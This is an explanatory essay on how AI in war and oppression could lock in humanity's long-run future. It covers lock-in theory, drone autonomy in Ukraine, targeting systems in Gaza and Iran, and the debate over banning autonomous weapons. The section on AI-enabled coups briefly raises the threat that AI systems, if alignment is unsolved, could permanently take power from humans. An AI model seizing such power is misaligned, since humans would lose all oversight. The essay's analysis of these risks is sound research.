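# How the use of AI in war and oppression could change humanity's long-run future

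## What would it mean for war or oppression to divert the long-run future?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets, and governments use it to watch and control people. Most of the debate about these uses concerns the people they harm now. Some philosophers and AI researchers also worry that a war fought with AI, or a dictatorship that relies on it, could leave civilisation on a worse course for thousands to billions of years, which they call the long-run future. This claim depends on several smaller claims about weapons, politics, technology and ethics, and someone can accept some of them while doubting others.

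Two imaginary dictatorships come to power in the same year and kill the same number of people in their first two decades, but they have very different effects on the long-run future. The first then loses a war and falls. The survivors hold trials and rebuild, and after a few centuries the country is much as it would have been anyway. The second never falls, because nobody outside is strong enough to defeat it, nobody inside can organise against it, and each set of rulers hands the same system on to the next.

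No totalitarian regime has so far proved permanent. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites these cases as proof that a short regime can do enormous harm, and comparing them with a permanent regime does not make their crimes any less serious. A war, however, could last only three weeks and still change the future permanently if it killed everyone or gave one victor permanent control of the world.

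### Trajectories

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Beckstead (2013) used the word "trajectory" for a rough summary of how the future unfolds. He suggested picturing it as a set of graphs whose curves track wealth, happiness, scientific and cultural development, or how well things are going overall, over time. A good deed can have a proximate benefit, such as a cured child. It can also speed up development, so that the world moves along the same curves sooner, or change the shape of the curves, which Beckstead calls a trajectory change.

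Harms can be classified in the same way. A war that kills a million people does terrible proximate harm. If it also ruins a continent's industry, it may delay development by thirty years, after which everything proceeds as before. The war changes the trajectory if the world never returns to the path it would otherwise have followed.

Simple arithmetic shows why the last category gets so much attention. Suppose civilisation will last a million years and each ordinary year has one unit of value. A tyranny that makes twenty years worthless and then vanishes destroys twenty units. A change that makes every later year worse by one part in a thousand destroys about a thousand units, though people living through it might hardly notice. This calculation assumes that a distant year counts as much as a present one and that the value of years adds up. Beckstead defends assumptions of this kind at length,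 but admits that he isn't very confident in his conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the change persists and that someone can foresee its direction, which critics doubt. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that such distant effects may be nearly impossible to predict.

Few events change a trajectory even when they look momentous. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, Beckstead notes, someone else would have done so a little later. The US Constitution is a better candidate: a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have come out differently, and it is now hard to amend. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the same idea, lists three tests. The effect has to be extremely long-lasting, it must not have been going to happen anyway, and it has to matter morally. For wars the second test is the easiest to forget.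 If one state was already on the way to dominating its rivals, a victory that merely brings the date forward fails it. (The essay keeps the term for changes other than preventing an existential catastrophe. Beckstead treats preventing one as the extreme case of a trajectory change, and his wider usage suits a subject in which a war might do either.)

### Lock-in

Some trajectory changes leave much less room for later surprises, and for these the literature has the word lock-in. The fullest definition comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence: AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. On their definition, lock-in of some feature of the future happens at a given time if two things are true:

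- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather. Suppose that before a world war, this observer gives a 25 per cent chance to each of four outcomes, namely a world of rival states, a democratic federation, a single world autocracy, and ruin. If the observer gives the autocracy a 97 per cent chance after the war, then the war was a lock-in event, even if none of the peace treaty's terms last a decade.

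Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it depends on who is able to change what, which is hard to specify when, for instance, the beings in charge have been built to dislike change. William MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers who keep a society in one shape forever may be able to change it but never do. He also concedes that the newer definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify how much the odds must change. Under that definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, which is social scientists' term for cases where an early accident makes it difficult to switch later.

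Global value lock-in is a special case that matters a good deal for oppression. It happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible, and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside that range. Finnveden and colleagues count lock-in that persists for millions of years, even if not forever, as long as it substantially affects how valuable the future is.

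Lock-in is not bad by definition, since a permanent guarantee of basic rights would also be a form of lock-in. So anyone who warns that AI could entrench a regime still has to show that the regime would be bad.

### Existential catastrophes and risk factors

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-run potential. Nick Bostrom, who gave the idea its standard form, distinguished four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops most of the technology within its reach. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches that technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. A nuclear war from which industry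 never recovered would be a case of stagnation, and a technologically advanced world tyranny would be a case of flawed realisation.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses a simpler scheme based on what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He divides dystopias further by how many of their inhabitants want them. An EA Forum entry on the typology summarises the three kinds as undesired (wanted by none), enforced (wanted by some) and desired (wanted by most). Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual example of an enforced dystopia.

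Each scheme separates its categories by whether recovery is possible. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's people and recovery remains possible. One of their examples is authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance. They put a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the higher category, existential risk. Both regimes could use the same cameras and software, so an observer cannot tell which category a country falls into from its technology alone.

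Philosophers disagree about exactly what such a catastrophe destroys. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the rival definitions, some based on a loss of potential and others on a loss of expected value. The choice of definition makes little practical difference for extinction, but it can matter a lot for a dictatorship. If the leaders of a world regime could liberalise tomorrow but almost certainly never will, humanity arguably still has its potential but has lost nearly all the expected value of its future.

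*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom leaves out genocide even though it fits his own definition, since those who commit it seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth. The objection exposes a weakness in the comparison between the two dictatorships, because a regime that lasts four years can permanently destroy a people. But Bostrom's category is about the prospects of humanity as a whole, so most genocides would fall outside it. Beckstead's broader notion has room for them. He counts even the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin as a small trajectory change, and the destruction of a people and its language is a far greater one.

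Many dangers make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Ord calls these risk factors, and his main example is war between great powers. The definition, as he explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, rests on an imaginary button. Take the total existential risk over the coming century, then ask what it would be if someone could press a button and rule out great-power war:

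risk due to a factor = total risk now − total risk with the factor removed

These quantities overlap, so they cannot be added together. In an invented example, total risk is 10 per cent, ending great-power war alone might reduce it to 9, and ending engineered pandemics alone might reduce it to 7. Doing both might reduce it only to 6.5, since some of those pandemics would have come out of wartime laboratories. Ord himself calls the idea dangerous, because nearly anything people already care about can be described as a risk factor for something worse. His warning applies to military AI, which is two steps away from a permanent loss. It would have to make a great war more likely or more severe, and the war would then have to make a permanent loss more likely.

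### Which values does the worry depend on?

Calling one trajectory better than another is a value judgement, which data about weapons or surveillance cannot replace. The judgement that matters most here is the fairly modest one that it is very bad for people to permanently lose the ability to notice and correct their mistakes. Someone with no idea what the best society looks like can accept this, and has particular reason to, because they should expect present arrangements to contain errors that nobody has spotted. A socialist and a libertarian with quite different utopias in mind can both object to a government that no one may ever criticise or remove. They do have to agree that the lives of people in the distant future matter at least somewhat.

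Even a modest standard is not neutral, however. A believer who is certain of a creed sees no loss in fixing it forever. MacAskill's essay suggests that after AGI, a dictator's subjects would probably endorse the regime, because someone would have designed them to. People who care about correcting mistakes would find a great deal wrong with that society, but anyone who judges a society only by whether its members like it would have no objection.

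Preserving the ability to correct mistakes may itself require some lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every pressure except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Somebody has to choose those sources, and this is one reason critics distrust the whole field of existential risk research. A chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* warns of "response risk", the chance that the field's scholars will recommend measures that do net harm, and asks them to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to democratise their judgements. The request is reasonable, especially on this subject, because fear of permanent tyranny and fear of catastrophic war can each serve as an excuse for concentrating power.

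### Four routes

Present uses of AI could divert the long-run future by four main routes. One route can lead to another (a war can bring on a coup, and a coup can end in repression), so their probabilities, like those of risk factors, cannot simply be added. A route leads to a diverted future only if every step in it happens. If a route had three steps, each with a one in four chance given that the previous steps had happened, its probability would be one in 64.

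War could divert the long-run future most directly by destroying so much that civilisation never recovers. Discussions of this risk often focus on two kinds of military system: autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention, and decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions that a human should approve before anything happens. Arguments about both are usually about human control, meaning whether a person has enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene to be responsible for a use of force. Weak control might make a great war more likely, or let it escalate faster than leaders can follow. That is contested, but the claim that survivors would never rebuild is disputed even more. Grey and Segerie, who take existential risk seriously, cite an argument that such a collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

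War could also leave civilisation intact but under the control of one power. 80,000 Hours describes how a state with much better AI than its rivals might force them to obey by threats alone. No empire has come near to ruling the world. The Mongols, among the most successful conquerors in history, held about a fifth of its land. People disagree most about whether a lead in AI could ever be wide enough, and last long enough, to subdue every rival. Even if it could, the harm would depend on who won and what they did with the victory. MacAskill considers a world in which either the United States or China becomes the dominant power, and he expects the form of government might change dramatically over time in both cases. Who won could still affect how good the far future is.

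Repression could also divert the long-run future without a war. An autocracy is rule by a person or small group whom the governed cannot remove by regular means. Totalitarianism is autocracy that tries to control nearly all of public and private life. Such regimes have ended in the past because of foreign enemies, domestic resistance, and the death or departure of leaders. AI surveillance most obviously affects domestic resistance. A regime that is very hard to overthrow is still far from permanent, and whether one could become permanent is the most disputed part of this scenario. The argument that it could rests largely on institutions run by AGI, which in theory could keep the same goals for millions of years. The regime would also need influence beyond its own borders, or at least a secure share of world power. 80,000 Hours thinks that a totalitarian group in control of one of today's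 great powers may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-run future.

The fourth route is an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that formerly needed many willing people. Many successful coups have depended on soldiers or security forces who either took part or stood aside. If machines did the work of those forces and obeyed a handful of people, refusal by everyone else would matter much less. Whether AI could take over so much of the work is the most disputed link. That depends on how close AI comes to AGI and on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers or operators intend. Plotters would need aligned systems to have forces they could trust, and those forces would never disobey. But a failure to solve alignment should give little comfort. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, if people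 keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without solving it, humans, including the plotters, could permanently lose power.

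## How do armed forces use AI today?

An attack is a sequence of tasks, which soldiers call the kill chain, and software can now do most of them. How much control people keep depends on which tasks they still do, and how much time and information they have to do them. Suppose, for example, that a Ukrainian unit wants to stop a fuel truck on a road 100 kilometres behind the Russian front.

### One attack, step by step

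Armed forces use AI to detect possible targets, such as trucks. Analysts used to watch video for hours to find them, but image-recognition software can now search the footage for anything that looks like a vehicle. Software can also detect drones by their sound. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that picks up drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them to a shared digital map within 12 seconds.

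Next, recognition software identifies objects by comparing the camera image with examples that its developers supplied. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, stresses that the software does not understand the situation as an operator does. It may correctly identify a military model of truck without showing who is driving it or why.

A unit with ten drones and forty vehicles on the road to strike must rank its targets. In TWZ's 2026 interview *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that intelligence staff set priorities by type of vehicle and cargo, and that operators and AI tools both select targets. Other software gathers the information needed to rank them. Commanders once waited hours or days because their systems could not share data, according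 to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), and the American company Palantir now sells Ukraine a platform that combines satellite, drone and other feeds.

Then someone approves the attack, or it goes ahead without anyone's approval. International humanitarian law requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains. So identifying the truck correctly isn't enough to justify firing, for example if a bus full of schoolchildren pulls up beside it.

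After approval, a pilot or an onboard computer guides the weapon to the target, and then someone assesses the damage. Azov sometimes has one drone watch while another strikes, and software can help compare images from before and after the strike more quickly. A mistaken assessment can send a second drone to a wreck or take a working truck off the target list.

A remotely piloted drone can leave all these choices to a person, who steers it by video until it hits. A decision-support system covers only the steps before approval. With an autonomous weapon, a person approves the launch but not the attack on this particular truck, and may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Such weapons do not need AI. Automated air defences already attack targets without human intervention, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out, though only within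 narrow limits that people set in advance. A drone that only flies itself along a planned route to a fixed address is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a person chose the address.

### How a drone survives jamming

The best-documented use of AI in a weapon is in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Most of the drones it discusses are small first-person-view craft, whose pilots see through an onboard camera. Frontline operators told CSIS that ordinary missions with these drones succeed only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

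Jamming is a large part of the reason. A jammer transmits so much energy on the drone's radio frequency that the pilot's signal gets lost. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the connection fails just as the drone nears its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves about 45 to 65 metres.

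Last-mile guidance gets round jamming by removing the need for a radio link in the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, confirms it on the video feed while still outside the jammed zone, and flips a switch. From then on, an onboard computer finds the target in each camera image and steers the drone towards it. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs $50 to $100, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

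CSIS reports that this raises the hit rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since drones that each hit with probability *p* take an average of 1/*p* attempts per hit, which is about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But the figures come from people who make or use these systems, not from a controlled trial. They also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, so a drone may hit a tank without destroying it.

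In this arrangement the pilot still picks every target. A drone that loses contact after lock-on is similar to an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, which also carries out a decision a person has already made. CSIS concluded in early 2025 that weapons that find, select and engage targets by themselves were not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

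Robots can fight with no soldiers nearby and still be under human control. Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 using only ground robots and drones, but people steered the robots remotely. In 2026 President Zelensky announced that such machines had captured a Russian position with no infantry present, and that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. These figures show how far Ukraine has moved its soldiers from the fighting, but they are little evidence of whether people or software chose the targets.

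### When the drone does the searching

The Hornet is a better candidate for an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area before crashing into a target, from a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Perennial Autonomy. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, published by the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) reported that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets in Russia in about three months, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on a single unnamed defence source. If they are right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in one summer as there were AI-enhanced drones in its entire 2024 order.

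The Azov officer told TWZ that the AI in these drones can recognise a type of target and engage it without an operator. His corps does not want to rely on it that much, and its policy is that only the operator decides to strike. Ukraine's government-backed UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper *BILD*, similarly reports that the software highlights and prioritises objects and an operator approves the selected ones. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, describing a looser approach, in which Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

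Both accounts could be true of different flights. The officer has first-hand knowledge, but he speaks for one corps and has an obvious interest in sounding responsible. Brown describes what the system can do, which doesn't rule out human approval along the way. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Ukraine has a weapon that can select its own targets, and that at least one major user says it keeps a person in charge. That safeguard is then a rule, which a unit could relax if it lost its satellite connection or had too few operators.

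Searching for targets over long distances also creates more chances for error. One expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might malfunction and endanger friendly troops or civilians, and he expects drones to need operators for some time. Russian crews have adapted by painting trucks with white stripes and swirls to confuse recognition software, and they rely on nets and men with shotguns along critical roads. The officer estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about a tenth of the effort against drones.

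There is less evidence about Russia's AI drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine racing to develop drones that depend less on operators and can withstand jamming. Ukrainian military intelligence announced in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine can examine the wreckage, so the claim is more than rumour, but it still comes from Russia's enemy. Even if the V2U can select targets, that does not prove it has done so in combat.

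### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known AI systems used in Gaza propose targets for other weapons to attack. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* describes Habsora, which identifies buildings and other infrastructure, and Lavender, which identifies people. According to *The Guardian*, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers.

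Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) reviewed these reports and other public material in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. Lavender was more likely to classify people as militants if, for instance, they changed phones and addresses every few months, which is common in a war. Its identifications had an error margin of about 10 per cent. To meet performance standards, analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each proposed target, checking that the person was male.

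An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the army would have misidentified about 3,700 people even by its own loose definition. However, the error rate comes from a sample and may not hold for the whole list, and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. Checking that each target was a man would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male teacher or taxi driver. A person could therefore approve every strike without the understanding that human control requires.

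The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute these accounts, saying that analysts verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and internal directives. They have described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. The officers' accounts carry some weight because several of them described the same practices, but the officers are anonymous and the public has no logs to check their claims against. Sania and colleagues found little information about Lavender's safeguards and oversight, and could not confirm reports that the army has stopped using it.

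### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's proposal even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead an analyst to approve a wrong target, or to overlook a danger because the software did not flag it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment that tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and the experimenters varied whether a human or an AI system gave advice and how competent the adviser was made to sound.

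People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some reason to think that good training would help and that a brief introduction might make things worse. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers, so we can't infer from the study how an experienced but tired officer would behave.

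Quotas may be another, simpler cause of the reported practice in Gaza. An analyst who has to clear a certain number of names per shift will check each one quickly, whether or not she trusts the software. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would not slow down checks that are rushed to meet a quota.

### From Project Maven to the Iran war

The United States has used AI in targeting for longer than recent publicity suggests. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video automatically, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew the next year after employee protests, and Palantir took its place. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) distinguishes the recognition algorithms from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir display that combines the data for commanders. The algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia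 in December 2017.

Even when a person orders an attack, it can begin with a machine's detection, as it did in one early strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer who survived, said he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

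Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is a fair challenge to the claim that AI has made strikes more accurate, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes Maven aided is classified, and the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia in 2017. Direct figures on accuracy are scarce. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that the software did much worse in snow. Later versions may be more accurate.

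The largest test so far came in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck, 1,000 of them on the first day. As NDTV describes the process, Maven identifies objects and gives potential targets confidence scores. Once someone confirms a target, the system recommends weapons and ranks possible courses of action, and a human then orders the strike or seeks further approval. The system included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. War on the Rocks reports that Maven with Claude helped generate and prioritise targets.

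A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long officers considered each target, because planners can prepare an opening attack months ahead and many people can work in parallel. Central Command's total also doesn't show how many of the targets AI proposed. Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify targets and provide coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). His statement adds little independent evidence, because Iran is a party to the war and he cited published reports.

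On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Later investigations raised the question of whether outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process contributed, but public evidence does not show that AI selected the school. If outdated intelligence was the cause, requiring another person's approval might not have prevented the strike, because that person could have relied on the same information. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

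### Libya and Sudan

A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces opposed to the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar had pursued his retreating troops in 2020 with drones and weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection. Many articles cite this as the first time an autonomous weapon attacked people. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must choose the target.

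Claims that machines have chosen targets in Sudan are also hard to verify. Both sides in the civil war that began there in 2023 have used drones heavily, but a drone strike alone is no evidence that a machine chose the target. Investigators can often identify a munition from its fragments, but they can rarely tell whether it was flying in an autonomous mode.

### Military programmes in late 2026

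The US military's use of AI extends well beyond individual weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is used mainly in the second, to sort and analyse incoming information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications, which does not mean letting AI order a launch. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure progress. Tehran Times, citing CSIS and Pentagon statements, reports that nearly all US combatant commands now use Maven regularly. The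 Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons permits them under conditions, including "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

China has published its ambitions for military AI, but it has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no comparable combat record. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military described a plan to use big data and AI to find weak points in American forces quickly and strike them with precision weapons. The Pentagon's account is a rival's reading of Chinese doctrine, and neither document shows how well the systems work or who approves their proposals. Russia has extensive combat experience, but much of the public information about its AI comes from Ukraine.

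Nobody outside the armed forces involved can say how many attacks have been made without a human decision. A News notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in individual attacks. The difficulty is partly in defining a human decision, since a person who launches a drone towards a road has decided something. Counting would require records of when each approval was given, what the operator could see, and which mode the weapon flew in, and armies keep those records secret. If Rozouvan's source is right about the Hornets, the number of strikes in that campaign that no operator individually approved could be zero or could exceed five thousand.

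## Should weapons that choose their own targets be banned?

A Hornet drone searching a Russian supply road may kill a driver no person decided to kill. Around 100 governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as do the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose negotiating one now. Few supporters want to ban every autonomous weapon, because that would include the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. Much of the argument is therefore about which weapons to ban.

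### Can a machine obey the law of war?

Telling civilians from combatants is much harder for software than recognising a tank. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a soldier trying to surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers.

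Proportionality, weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, is even harder to automate. Suppose a fuel truck is passing a bus with twelve passengers. Software might count the passengers, but the value of destroying the truck depends on facts a drone's camera cannot show, such as whether a Russian brigade is about to run out of fuel. Opponents of a ban reply that a commander can make this judgement beforehand, for example by letting the drone search for targets for one hour on a road that civilians have left. That is a good answer for a short flight over a small area, but the longer the drone flies and the further it roams, the more likely it is that the facts have changed since the commander made the judgement.

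The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, arguing that machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and feels no fear or desire for revenge. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

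The survey is good evidence that soldiers often behave badly, but it doesn't show that a machine would behave better. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until machines can match human conduct. Older automated weapons have made lethal mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, which are largely automated, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

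Consistency, which Arkin's supporters count as an advantage, can also make errors worse. If ten thousand drones run the same software and encounter a new type of ambulance, they might all attack it. Soldiers will make different mistakes, and some will notice that others are wrong. But engineers who discover the fault could correct every drone overnight, which no army can do with its soldiers.

### Who answers for a wrongful death?

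The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmer may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and cannot foresee everything it will do after learning from experience. The commander who sent it out could not control which target it picked. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. If none of the three can be held responsible, there is a responsibility gap, where no one is to blame for a death that would be a crime if a soldier had chosen it.

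Critics answer that a commander who launches a weapon he knows is unreliable is reckless, as he would be if he shelled a town without looking. A state could also make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, though Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for choices he could not control. And under international law, a state owes reparations for its forces' unlawful acts even if no individual is guilty.

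For today's weapons, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. Someone who launches a Hornet towards a road knows roughly what it will attack, and Sparrow had much more independent machines in mind. But proving recklessness requires records of what the operator knew, and armies rarely release them. Human approval does not guarantee accountability either, as the Syrian farm labourer Barakat found when the US military rejected his claim.

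### Is it undignified to die by algorithm?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects even to a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether the reasons are good enough. He compares the decision to a criminal trial, in which we expect a person to weigh the case even if a computer could predict the verdict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes a similar view, calling such machines "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" in a statement that Fox News reported.

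An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that acting on it could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers attacking a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill eight. Someone who rejects the weapons on grounds of dignity has to accept two more deaths, and that reason might not comfort the victims' families. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, yet few people think this makes artillery uniquely degrading.

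Asaro can reply that the crew's commander at least judged this attack on this place to be justified. He can also deny that we may violate one person's rights to get a better overall outcome, just as most people deny that a surgeon may kill one patient to save two. But his argument is hard to limit to weapons that target people, because a drone that chooses to attack a tank also kills the people inside. Anyone who fully accepts the argument should therefore want a wider ban than the one the ICRC proposes.

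### Speed and soldiers' safety

Some attacks leave people little time to decide how to respond. If a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, the crew have about 83 seconds before it hits if it travels at 300 metres a second, and about 28 seconds if it travels at 900. If a dozen missiles arrive together, approving each interception separately could take so long that a missile gets through and sinks the ship.

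The need for speed is a decisive reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it gives much less support to drones that roam a road for an hour, because the attacker has no need to hurry. Defenders of wider autonomy answer that an enemy with fully automatic weapons would act faster everywhere, so a force that waited for human decisions would lose. That may be true, but it also gives both sides a reason to want a limit that binds the other.

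Autonomous weapons can also protect the soldiers who use them, and armies have a duty not to waste their soldiers' lives. But remote control already takes soldiers out of the vehicle. Autonomy helps most where jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and much of that problem can be solved by last-mile guidance, which steers the weapon to a target the pilot has already chosen. Critics fear that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own people.

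### Scale, spread and refusal

Flying 100,000 remotely piloted drones at once takes 100,000 pilots. If the drones choose their own targets, people still have to build, load and launch them, but nobody has to decide to kill each victim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that this makes such drones potential weapons of mass destruction. If a small armed drone costs $500 and its guidance module costs $100, a force of 100,000 would cost $60 million, less than the price of one modern fighter jet.

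Large massacres have usually needed many willing people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Organisers with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people and would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

Nuclear weapons already let a few people kill millions, but a nuclear attack ruins the territory and invites retaliation. Drones could kill the people in a city, or only its men, and leave the buildings standing. A better objection is that defenders can fight back, as Russian truck crews already do, and a modern army would shoot down many of the drones in a swarm. That does very little for civilians whose own army launches the swarm. So the danger of mass killing is probably greatest for people without an army to defend them.

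These weapons may also spread beyond states. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against them, warns in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or build some kinds. A News reports that the UN human rights office has given a similar warning about weapons that target people. Opponents of a treaty reply that criminals would ignore it.

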